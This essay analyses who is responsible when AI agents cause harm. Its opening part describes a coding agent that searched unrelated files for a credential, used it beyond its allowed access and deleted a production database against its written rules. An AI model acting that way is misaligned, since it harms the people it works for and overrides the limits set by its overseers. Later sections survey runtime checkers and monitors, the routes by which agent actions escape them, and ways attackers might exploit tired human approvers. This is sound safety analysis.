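Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and puts off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. genxjamerican agrees that all three suppliers should be held accountable but objects that Crane omits his own responsibility. PocketOS chose an account-wide token, left it where the agent could read it, and relied on a backup feature that Railway described as still under development. Crane also doesn't explain what the routine task was, or why a credential problem led to a deletion rather than an error message. The Freedom of the Press Foundation similarly blames the loss in part on a decision to give an agent access to production. By Crane's account, however, nobody made that decision knowingly, because PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the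 token could do.

That is a fair excuse for misunderstanding the token, since Railway admits that its process steered customers towards too much access. It is a weaker excuse for having no independent backup, because Railway had published the warning and any company holding five years of customers' records has reason to check for such warnings.

No other party could have prevented the loss as easily as Railway, which is a good reason for Railway to bear a substantial share of it. The company already gave people who deleted volumes by hand two days to change their minds, and it had learnt on 13 April what happened to customers who lacked that protection. It then fixed the problem for everyone within about a week. Tom's Hardware read the company's explanation as an admission of some culpability. Railway can say in its defence that its API carried out an authenticated customer's request, and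 Abdelwahab notes that automated programs for testing and releasing software have long relied on this behaviour.

The argument over Cursor is about the difference between its marketing and its warnings. Crane quotes Cursor's claim to have "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop an agent from destroying production environments, while Cursor can point to its default approval step and its advice against switching that off. IMDA's working group thought that developers should not overstate how reliable their agents are and then fall back on sweeping disclaimers. Cursor's warnings were specific, though, and a customer who ignored them would have a weak complaint. In newer versions, the default has changed so that a language model judges many of the commands that a person once had to approve, and Cursor's *Run Modes* warns that this review "is not a security boundary". Customers can also use Cursor's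 hooks to run their own checks at set points in the agent's work. As the default relies more on a model's judgement, it becomes harder for Cursor to blame customers who leave it on.

Anthropic's responsibility depends largely on how one describes the failure. Some members of IMDA's group would limit model developers' duties to general risks, because developers cannot anticipate every use of their models. Anthropic could not have known that a token for web domains could also delete databases. But any coding agent might search unrelated files for a key and then use it destructively. That is a general risk, and Anthropic is best able to make its model less likely to do it. Leib's article includes no reply from Anthropic or Cursor to a request for comment.

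None of the companies is likely to succeed by arguing that the chain of events was too strange to foresee. IMDA explains that negligence generally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens, and accidental deletion is a familiar way to lose data. Nobody could have noticed the mistake and intervened in nine seconds, so the operator bears the least responsibility unless they approved the command or turned off the approval step.

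The rental firms had no say in these choices. Like Moffatt, they had dealt with only one company, so they would naturally seek compensation from PocketOS and leave it to recover what it could from its suppliers. Since Railway eventually restored the data, PocketOS's claim would mostly concern a lost weekend and the work of reconstructing bookings. Its success would depend heavily on Railway's terms of service.

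## Software that checks each action against a rule

PocketOS's agent broke its written safety rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes an early system that enforces an agent's rules in software rather than relying on the agent to follow them. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son. A rule specifies a trigger (the agent is about to make a transfer), a check (the recipient is not a verified family member) and a response (ask the user to confirm). The transfer to the son goes through at once, but a transfer to a new colleague called Bob has to wait for the user's answer.

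Newer systems use more elaborate rules, but most follow the same loop:

1. The model proposes an action, such as a transfer of a certain sum to a certain account.
2. A checker outside the model intercepts the proposal before it takes effect.
3. The checker evaluates its rules against the proposal and, in some systems, against what the agent has already done.
4. It allows the action, blocks it, changes it or refers it to a person.
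5. It records the proposal, the rules that applied and the decision.

Rules can conflict, so the designers have to decide which ones prevail. In the program that *Agentao* (2026) describes, some bans apply before any ordinary rule, and a broad permission cannot override a restriction set for a single task. A checker can also crash, or meet an action that no rule covers. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AgenticRei, that refuses the action in both cases. This is safer, but it means a fault in the checker can stop every agent in the company.

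The checker is also of little use if the agent can bypass it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes between a checker that every action must pass through and one that the agent's software can choose to skip, and treats only the first as a guarantee.

### Two permitted steps, one forbidden sequence

Suppose the furniture maker's agent may read customer records, so that it can answer questions about deliveries, and may send email, so that it can write to suppliers. The firm does not want it to read the records and then email them to a stranger. Ordinary permissions can't express that restriction, because they depend only on which agent is acting and what type of action it proposes, and this agent is allowed both types. The firm could withdraw one permission, but then the agent could do only half its job.

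Kaptein and colleagues therefore define a policy as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number between 0 and 1

A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and owner. P is the path, which is every step the agent has completed so far in the task, with each step's input and output. The proposed action is s, and Σ is the state of the organisation, including what its other agents have done. The function returns the probability that s would violate the policy. An ordinary permission is a special case that ignores P and Σ and returns only 0 or 1. A prompt instruction makes some paths less likely without evaluating any of them, so it is not a policy in this sense.

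One of their sample policies scores attempts to send data outside the organisation. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read and, when the agent proposes to send something out, divides that data's sensitivity rating by the maximum on the scale. If the firm rates its customer records 6 out of 10, an email to an outside address scores 0.6 once the agent has read them. If the agent has read nothing sensitive, the same email scores 0. Another sample policy discourages very long runs by raising the score as the number of steps grows. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that has completed ten scores 0.1.

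The checker then combines the scores of all n policies:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If the agent tries to send an outside email after reading the records, v = 1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.64. Suppose the firm allows actions with v below 0.3, refers those between 0.3 and 0.8 to a person, and blocks those above 0.8. The outcomes after ten steps are as follows.

| Proposed action | Sensitive data already read? | Ordinary permission | Data policy | Length policy | Combined score | Outcome |
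|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | No | 0 (allowed) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | Goes ahead |
| Send an outside email | No | 0 (allowed) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | Goes ahead |
| Send an outside email | Yes | 0 (allowed) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.64 | Referred to a person |

The person's answer becomes a new step in the path, where later checks can find it, though this doesn't ensure that the person reviewed the email properly. Another of Kaptein and colleagues' sample policies requires human approval before a high-risk agent takes any external action, and it accepts an approval from anywhere earlier in the path. Taken literally, this policy would let a supervisor's approval of a harmless email to a timber merchant at step 3 also cover sending out the customer list at step 40. A better rule would tie each approval to a particular message and recipient.

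The organisation's state matters when a forbidden sequence involves several agents. Kaptein and colleagues imagine a financial firm with one agent that advises on confidential deals and another that trades. If the advisory agent reads a deal's papers and then delegates a task to the trading agent, each stays within its own permissions. Only a record covering both agents shows that information may have crossed the barrier between them.

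The formula for combining scores gives the probability of at least one violation only if the policies are statistically independent. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64, which is high enough to send a harmless action to a supervisor. If all twenty scores reflect the same underlying concern, the true probability could be as low as 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that a large set of policies may together block an action that no single policy would block.

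The score of 0.6 reflects how sensitive the firm considers its customer records, not the probability of a violation. A customer who asks for a copy of her own record, for example, is entitled to receive it by email. To calibrate the scores so that about 70 per cent of the actions scoring 0.7 turned out to be violations, the firm would need many past runs in which people had marked the actual violations. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration their central open problem, and they report no experiments. The product they describe as an example, made by a company to which two of them belong, treats the scores as ratings of severity.

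*ProbGuard* (2025) learns from past runs how likely an agent is to move between safe and unsafe states, and intervenes when the probability of remaining safe drops below a threshold chosen by the user. It also calculates how far off its estimates might be, given the limited number of past runs. That calculation is of little use once the deployer changes the model or adds a tool, since the old runs may no longer resemble the new ones.

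### Duties that follow from a permission

The rules so far decide whether an action may happen. Organisations also attach duties to what they permit. A company may let staff install software, for instance, on condition that they tell the head of security. AgenticRei expresses such conditions in deontic logic, the logic of what is permitted, forbidden and required. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with a payments agent at a financial firm:

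- A prohibition stops the agent from making high-value payments on its own authority.
- A permission allows such a payment if the request carries an approval from the treasury authority named in the policy. A separate priority rule ranks this permission above the prohibition.
- An obligation attached to the permission requires a report to FinCEN, the financial crime bureau of the US Treasury, within 15 days.
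- A dispensation, or exemption, cancels the duty to report if the other party to the payment is legally exempt.

(American law requires these reports for large cash transactions, so the example illustrates the mechanism better than the law.)

When the checker permits the payment, it records the obligation to file a report with FinCEN before the agent receives the result. The entry lists who must do what, to whom they owe it and by when, and a missed deadline triggers an alert. An investigator could therefore see that somebody owed FinCEN a report and did not file it. But in this example the payments agent owes the report, so the firm would also have to name a person or department for the entry to support accountability.

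The checker also can't make the agent file the report. Joshi and colleagues point out that the checker will certainly issue an obligation, but whether the agent fulfills it depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. They hope to use signed receipts from the recipient as proof, so that a report counts as filed only when FinCEN has confirmed it.

For each decision, AgenticRei records which rule applied, who had issued any credentials and which version of the policy was in force. The record leaves out the values in the request, so it might show that the agent made a payment under the approved-payment rule but not the amount. Joshi and colleagues concede that the firm would have to store the request itself to reproduce a decision in full. Storing requests creates a different risk, because the audit trail will then contain much of the data that the rules are meant to protect.

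Keeping the limits inside the policy also makes "authority creep" easier to detect. Joshi and colleagues use this term for a firm gradually relaxing an agent's confirmation requirements until the agent is moving large sums under controls designed for a cautious trial. If the payment limit is part of the policy, raising it creates a new version that an auditor can find. The system does not yet specify who may raise the limit, and Joshi and colleagues list a formal procedure for delegating that power among their open problems.

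### How well the checks work

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tests a checker that follows sensitive data from file to file. In one example, a coding agent uploads a status report to an outside website, which the rules allow. The agent then copies a confidential inventory of the company's servers into the report and issues the same upload command again. Tether blocks the second upload because the report acquired the inventory's "sensitive" label when the agent copied the data.

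Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the computer's files and holds back any outgoing request. It then compares what the command does with the rules. If the rules permit it, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the request; otherwise it discards both. The policy used in the tests also stops an agent from reading any file labelled secret. A rule like that could have stopped PocketOS's agent from obtaining the token, but only if somebody had labelled the file containing it as secret.

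The researchers replayed recorded runs of coding agents, some of which combined an ordinary task with a harmful one. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7 per cent. On the same runs, the language model that reviews commands in Claude Code's Auto Mode caught 91.6 per cent of the harmful runs and raised false alarms in 9.7 per cent of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave that model Tether's policy to read, its false-alarm rate fell to 3.5 per cent, but it caught slightly fewer harmful runs (89.2 per cent).

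The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action. According to Sistla and colleagues, 22 per cent of the runs in one benchmark and 28 per cent in the other depended on the meaning of some content. For example, an agent might make a malicious change to code it had permission to edit, which no rule about files and network connections would detect. The researchers also refined their 24 rules by trying them on benchmark runs, so the rules would probably make more mistakes in an unfamiliar workplace.

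False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent produces about 47 false alarms for every harmful run. A firm that sent every alarm to a supervisor would risk approval fatigue.

Fixed rules suit an agent with a narrow job, but a general assistant may need to send money for one request and should not send any for the next. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. The model normally sees only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a malicious web page or email that the agent reads later can't influence the rules. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require the agent to read the transaction list first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

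Such a policy might not have protected the furniture maker from the forged invoice. If the rule requires each payment to match an invoice that the agent has read, a payment to the fraudster's account would comply.

Progent, another checker, applies rules to the tools an agent may use and the details of each request. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports revised results for Progent. Both Progent and Sapien have been tested on AgentDojo, a set of short office, travel and banking tasks that an attacker tries to disrupt. Sapien's designers also tested it on Toolathlon, whose tasks are much longer.

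| System | Test | Attacks | Effect on ordinary tasks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | Recorded runs of coding agents | Blocked 344 of 344 | Wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless runs | Sistla and colleagues |
| Sapien | AgentDojo | Ruled out 93–95% of 949, depending on the model | Agent completed 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks | Tiffany and colleagues |
| Sapien | Toolathlon | Ruled out 65% of 212; a simple list of allowed tools ruled out 32% | Success rate within 4% of an agent with no policy | Tiffany and colleagues |
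| Progent | AgentDojo | Success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Completion rate fell from 79.4% to 76.3% | *Where Agent Defenses Fail* |

Progent's figure of 1.0 per cent is not directly comparable with Sapien's, which looks worse, because the tests measured different things. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, and tested whether the rules left any way to succeed. Progent's figure is the share of attacks that worked, so attacks that failed because the model ignored them also lower it. Sapien did worse on Toolathlon because the attacks there misused tools that the task required.

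Checks can also help an agent complete more tasks. An agent under attack completed 61.3 per cent of its tasks with Progent and 54.0 per cent without it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a few simple checks could raise an agent's success rate by stopping it from corrupting a database in ways that would have made its task impossible.

These checks are rarely too slow to use. Wang and colleagues' AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe code runs while adding only milliseconds, and AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds per decision in preliminary measurements. Sapien's fixed checks took under a millisecond, but writing the policy took between 43 and 148 seconds per task on average. That delay is tolerable for a long job but would more than double the time many short ones take.

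### Missing rules and unseen actions

A checker can follow its rules perfectly even when the rules are wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports that a checker judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, but its authors had designed the scenarios together with the rules. They acknowledge that the result shows the software does what its specification requires, but provides little evidence about situations they didn't include.

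Rules about categories leave fewer actions uncovered. In AgenticRei, a single ban on reading protected health information also covers genetic test results, if somebody has classified them as health information. Refusing every action that no rule permits also helps, but it blocks useful work that nobody anticipated.

A language model can write useful rules, but it also makes mistakes. When Wang and colleagues tried this for household robots, 96 per cent of the actions that the generated rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71 per cent of the hazards. Sapien's generated policies could be too strict as well as too loose. One blocked a legitimate action because it required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

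Even a well-written rule has no effect on an action that never reaches the checker. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) identifies fifteen routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements for checking them. Many commercial products are gateways, which sit between the agent and its registered tools and check only the requests that pass through them. PocketOS's agent sent its deletion command straight to Railway's API, so such a gateway would probably have missed it.

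Five of the fifteen routes got past every arrangement except checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so adding more checkers elsewhere would not have covered them. But kernel checks can detect that a program opened a file and cannot identify which task or tool was involved. A rule such as "pay only the supplier on this invoice" needs that information. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining checks at different levels.

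The paper's practical tests covered only four of the fifteen routes, and the rest of its analysis is based on how the systems are designed. "Checked" also means only that an action reached the checker, which may still have made the wrong decision. Even so, the method could help to divide responsibility. If a supplier publishes which routes its product covers, a deployer who leaves the others open will find it hard to blame the supplier for actions that get through them.

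### What a checker can guarantee

Some gaps would remain no matter how carefully people wrote the rules. Amer and colleagues proved that no filter can enforce a policy perfectly if no algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. Their theorem assumes that the model can produce any finite string, that the filter always reaches a verdict, and that the policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings.

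If somebody had a perfect filter, they could use it to find out whether a particular string was forbidden. They would search through prompts and random choices until the model produced that string, then check whether the filter blocked it. The search would always end, because the model can produce every string. Together, the search and the filter would be an algorithm that decides whether any given string violates the policy, so if no such algorithm exists, a perfect filter can't exist either.

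For some policies, no algorithm can correctly decide whether every program complies. Suppose a policy forbids any program that would delete a database. If an instruction to delete the database is added to the end of an otherwise harmless program, the new program is harmful only if the original one finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. A filter that blocks every harmful program must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

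Checking is easier for a monitor that runs alongside the program, because it can wait until the program is about to carry out the deletion instead of having to predict it. Amer and colleagues prove that a perfect monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. The furniture maker's ban on outside email after the agent has read customer records meets this condition, since the monitor only needs to record whether the agent has opened them. The guarantee depends on the monitor detecting every action and being able to stop it, and many of the products that Toyoda and colleagues examined do not meet this requirement.

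Monitoring does not help if the harm comes from what the agent delivers. Suppose the rule forbids emailing anyone a program that would delete their files. Before the message is sent, the monitor has to determine what the program would do on the recipient's computer, which is the same problem the filter has.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to real models, because their output length is limited. For any fixed limit, a perfect filter exists in principle, although if the policy is undecidable, no general method can construct the filter from the limit alone. A firm can also restrict its agents to programs that are certain to finish within a known number of steps, and test those programs by running them.

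For any pattern of ordinary use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one, though there may be no general method for finding it. A low average error rate is less reassuring when an attacker is searching for the cases the filter gets wrong. Amer and colleagues therefore advise against requiring that a system "never" produce something defined by its meaning or effect. They recommend that the policy state which errors are acceptable, how often, under what conditions of use and against what kind of attacker.

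### Choosing a rule and enforcing it

Someone has to decide which errors to tolerate, because a checker cannot. Amer and colleagues distinguish the policymaker, who must justify what a rule is meant to protect, from the people who turn that purpose into a precise rule and apply it.

In the email example, a manager decided that customer records should stay inside the firm. Somebody then rated the records at 6 out of 10 and set 0.3 as the score at which an action goes to a person for review. If they had rated the records at 2, the email would have scored 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28, and the checker, working as designed, would have let it go out without review.

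The supplier of the checker should answer for it if the software miscalculates the score or misses an email the supplier promised it would inspect. The deployer is responsible for the rating of 2, whichever employee chose it. Amer and colleagues say the same person may be both policymaker and enforcer, and insist that dividing the work must not make the responsibilities disappear. They cite earlier research on "agency laundering", in which people use a technology to obscure their responsibility and avoid explaining themselves.

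Automatically written policies make that easier, even when nobody intends it. Tiffany and colleagues present it as an advantage that Sapien protects users without people writing or auditing the rules. If one of its policies lets an agent change the wrong file, no employee will have chosen that rule, and perhaps none will have read it. But the deployer chose to let a model write the rules and could have required a person to review the ones for high-risk tasks. A record of the policy version, like the one AgenticRei keeps, identifies the rule that was in force. The deployer also needs to record who adopted the rule, or who decided that nobody had to adopt it.

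## What a human approver can answer for: permission prompts and a convicted safety driver

A checker that refers an action to a person depends on that person paying attention, and Uber's self-driving test cars depended on their safety drivers in much the same way. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself and had approached her at about 45 mph. The operator was Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, who sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Uber was both developer and deployer, because it had built the driving system and was testing it with its own staff.

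### Why the car did not brake

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the car could have stopped in just over two seconds with full braking. But the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object, back to a vehicle and eventually to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It was not designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

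The software did not calculate that Herzberg was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact. An enforced rule then stopped it from braking hard. If avoiding a crash required more than a set amount of braking, the software waited for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the driver a chance to take over. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver got no signal that the pause had begun. Once it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Vasquez got that alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

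The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking. Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash.

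Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone, and she had been looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

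### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers and a lack of protection against automation complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Automation complacency is the poor monitoring that sets in when a system rarely fails. It is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. The NTSB does not determine fault or liability.

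The findings about Uber are still serious. About five months before the crash, the company stopped putting a second employee in each car. Cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. So Uber knew that some drivers were looking at their phones and could have found out how many. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings, although she had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

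Prosecutors treated the company and the driver differently. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She recommended further analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable".

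Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure despite having limited control over it, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

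Vasquez had more control than that description suggests, and the case for holding her responsible is strong. She could brake or steer at any moment. Uber had given her three weeks of training, which included motorised pedestrian dummies, and had told her not to use her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an *Arizona State Law Journal* article, questions whether anyone could reasonably have responded instantly. Nobody could have responded to the alert in time, but her job was to watch the road whether or not an alert sounded.

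Complacency partly excuses a wandering mind, but it is a much weaker excuse for streaming a television show throughout the drive. The NTSB calls the safety driver's distraction both a typical effect of complacency and, in one instance, deliberate.

So Vasquez was at fault, but Elish's idea still partly explains the outcome. Vasquez was convicted over a death that Uber's decisions had made more likely. The company's later changes, none of which she could have made herself, show how much it could have done. Uber put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that raised an alarm when a driver looked away for several seconds, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. It reported no increase in false alarms from removing the pause, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

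### Approving what a coding agent does

A programmer who answers an agent's permission prompts seems to have an easier job than Vasquez had. The agent displays a command and waits, so the programmer does not have to spot the danger within seconds, although no software can make the programmer read the command.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.) Anthropic attributes this to experienced users no longer approving each step and instead watching the agent and intervening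 when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though part of the difference arises simply because people who approve every step have less reason to interrupt.

The study does not show that this kind of supervision works better. A user might interrupt to prevent a disaster, or only because they remembered another requirement. The figures also do not include how many harmful actions went ahead unnoticed. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up. The data come from one company's product, used mostly by people who can read code, so the findings are weak evidence about a clerk who supervises payments.

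In a later post about Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of its permission prompts. This figure by itself is weak evidence of approval fatigue, though it is often taken as a sign of it. If 93 per cent of the commands were sensible, a perfectly careful programmer would have approved the same share. To detect fatigue, a deployer would need to know whether people still refuse bad requests and whether they spend less time on each request as the day goes on.

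Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents not only tires people but also weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They say a programmer using an agent must finish a task while also judging each command, remembering the agent's plan and foreseeing what could go wrong, as the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. Under this workload, people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

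The longer-term part of the argument comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its supervisors get less practice, which leaves them least prepared for the rare moments when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues add that the agents could get worse too. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success when training its models, approvals from tired people will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary or an oversimplified plan.

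The evidence for these claims is uneven. Decades of research, in settings from air traffic control to industrial monitoring, support the claim that people monitor reliable machines badly. The evidence that supervisors lose skills comes largely from people using chatbots and other AI tools, not supervising agents, and includes personal accounts and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training as a possibility, not something anyone has observed in a deployed agent.

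They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. That difference is real, but Anthropic's figures suggest that people do adapt to agents in some way. Nobody has yet shown whether people get better at supervising agents or only become more comfortable with them.

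Samir Passi, of the research institute Data & Society, argues that the transparency agents currently offer is incompatible with effective oversight. Agents display their processing in whatever form the system produces it, and users rarely examine each detail. A fluent explanation can also make a wrong action more persuasive. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit these weaknesses by wearing people down with requests or by having an agent present a harmful action in a harmless-looking summary.

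### How missed harms grow with the number of requests

A calculation with invented but not extreme numbers shows why the volume of requests matters so much. Suppose a supervisor at the furniture maker has one hour a day for approving an agent's actions, and one request in 500 is harmful. A proper check takes 90 seconds and catches 90 per cent of harmful actions, while a glance takes five seconds and catches 10 per cent.

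If the supervisor receives *n* requests and uses the full hour, the number she can check properly, *x*, satisfies:

90*x* + 5(*n* − *x*) = 3,600

She can check every request when there are 40, but when there are 200 she can properly check about 31 and has to glance at the rest. The results over a year of 250 working days are as follows.

| Requests per day | Time needed to check all properly | Share she can check properly | Harmful actions per year | Harmful actions missed |
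|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 hour | 100% | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.5 hours | 36% | 50 | 30 |
| 200 | 5 hours | 15% | 100 | 78 |
| 400 | 10 hours | 5% | 200 | 172 |

Ten times as many requests lead to about 86 times as many missed harms, because there are more harmful actions to catch and the supervisor catches a smaller share of them. At 720 requests a day, she could only glance at each one.

The calculation assumes that her checks are as good at the end of the hour as at the beginning, which makes her seem more effective than she would be. It also assumes that she chooses at random which requests to check, which makes her seem less effective, because a supervisor who knows the business would look harder at a new supplier than at the weekly electricity bill.

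The numbers also help explain automation bias. At 40 requests a day, she would get a harmful one about every two and a half weeks. If she approved everything without looking, she would be right 99.8 per cent of the time, and on most days she would have no reason to think she was doing the job badly.

### When it is fair to blame the approver

Suppose one of the missed requests is the forged invoice, and the supervisor's name is on the approval. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish being answerable from being to blame. People are answerable if others are entitled to demand their reasons. They can give a justification, which means that nothing was wrong with what happened, or an excuse, which concedes that something was wrong but gives a reason why blaming them would be unfair. They are open to blame only if they have neither.

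On this view, a person can be answerable without being at fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot answer for harm they had no opportunity to avoid at the time. Baum and colleagues reply that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. In their main example, a research group leader has an agent handle her correspondence. If it reveals a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen, she still owes the draft's author an explanation, because she chose what the agent could do and how often to inspect its work. She may well have a good explanation, in which case nobody should blame her.

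Baum and colleagues discuss a person who deploys an agent and sets its rules, whose position is quite different from that of an employee who approves an agent's requests. Their reasoning still helps divide responsibility at the furniture maker because it draws attention to who had the earlier opportunity to act. The supervisor should explain what she checked before releasing the payment. The finance director should explain why the approval screen didn't show that the bank details had changed, and why one person received 200 requests a day.

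Whether the supervisor has an excuse depends on what she knew, whether she was competent to judge the request, how much time she had, and whether she could really refuse. Her position can be compared with Vasquez's.

| Condition | Vasquez | The supervisor with 200 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knew that the car could fail and that phones were forbidden; had a clear view of the road | Sees the supplier's name and the amount, but not the changed bank details |
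| Competence | Three weeks of training and 73 runs on the route | Depends on whether she has handled invoices herself and knows the signs of fraud |
| Time | Two to four seconds to respond, if she had been watching | 18 seconds per request on average, when a proper check takes 90 |
| Power to refuse | Could brake or steer at any time | Has a "reject" button, but perhaps also a manager who complains about late payments |

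Vasquez meets all four conditions, although Uber made the job harder than it needed to be. The supervisor lacks knowledge and time, and possibly the power to refuse, so it would be unfair to blame her for the forged invoice. But if she realised that she could not check the requests properly and said nothing for a year, she should answer for her silence. It would be different if she had complained and the firm had ignored her.

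Almost every approval screen has a reject button, which makes it easy to overstate an approver's power to refuse. A supervisor whose bonus depends on paying suppliers promptly, for example, puts that bonus at risk when she rejects a payment. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an action should not benefit from its going ahead, and that firms should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

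Blaming one person does not reduce what others have to answer for. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a pie to be divided among the parties. Vasquez can be fully answerable for watching television, and Uber can be fully answerable for taking her colleague out of the car and not watching the recordings. Compensation is different because a court has to divide a fixed loss, and Baum and colleagues leave open how it should do so.

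They also insist that oversight requires time and attention. European Union law likewise requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to be effective, so naming an overseer is not enough. A firm that gives a supervisor 18 seconds per payment has in effect decided that most payments will go out unchecked, and it should answer for that decision.

### Fewer prompts, plans, interruptions and AI reviewers

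The most obvious remedy is to ask people less often. Suppose software screens the 200 daily requests, lets 160 through and refers 40 to the supervisor, including 90 per cent of the harmful ones. She now has time to check all 40 properly. Of the 100 harmful actions in a year, the software lets 10 through and she misses 9 more, so 19 go ahead instead of 78. Even a filter that makes mistakes helps a great deal, because she can concentrate on the requests most likely to be harmful.

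This depends on the software recognising the dangerous requests, which is hardest for kinds of harm nobody anticipated. The supervisor also cannot answer for the 10 harmful actions she never saw, so whoever set the filter is responsible for them.

Prompts can also contain better information. For the furniture maker, a line saying that the supplier's bank details changed yesterday would be more useful than a page of the agent's reasoning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking approvers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it does not influence them. They concede that users may dislike systems that demand more thought. A firm using such prompts would therefore have to reserve them for a few decisions.

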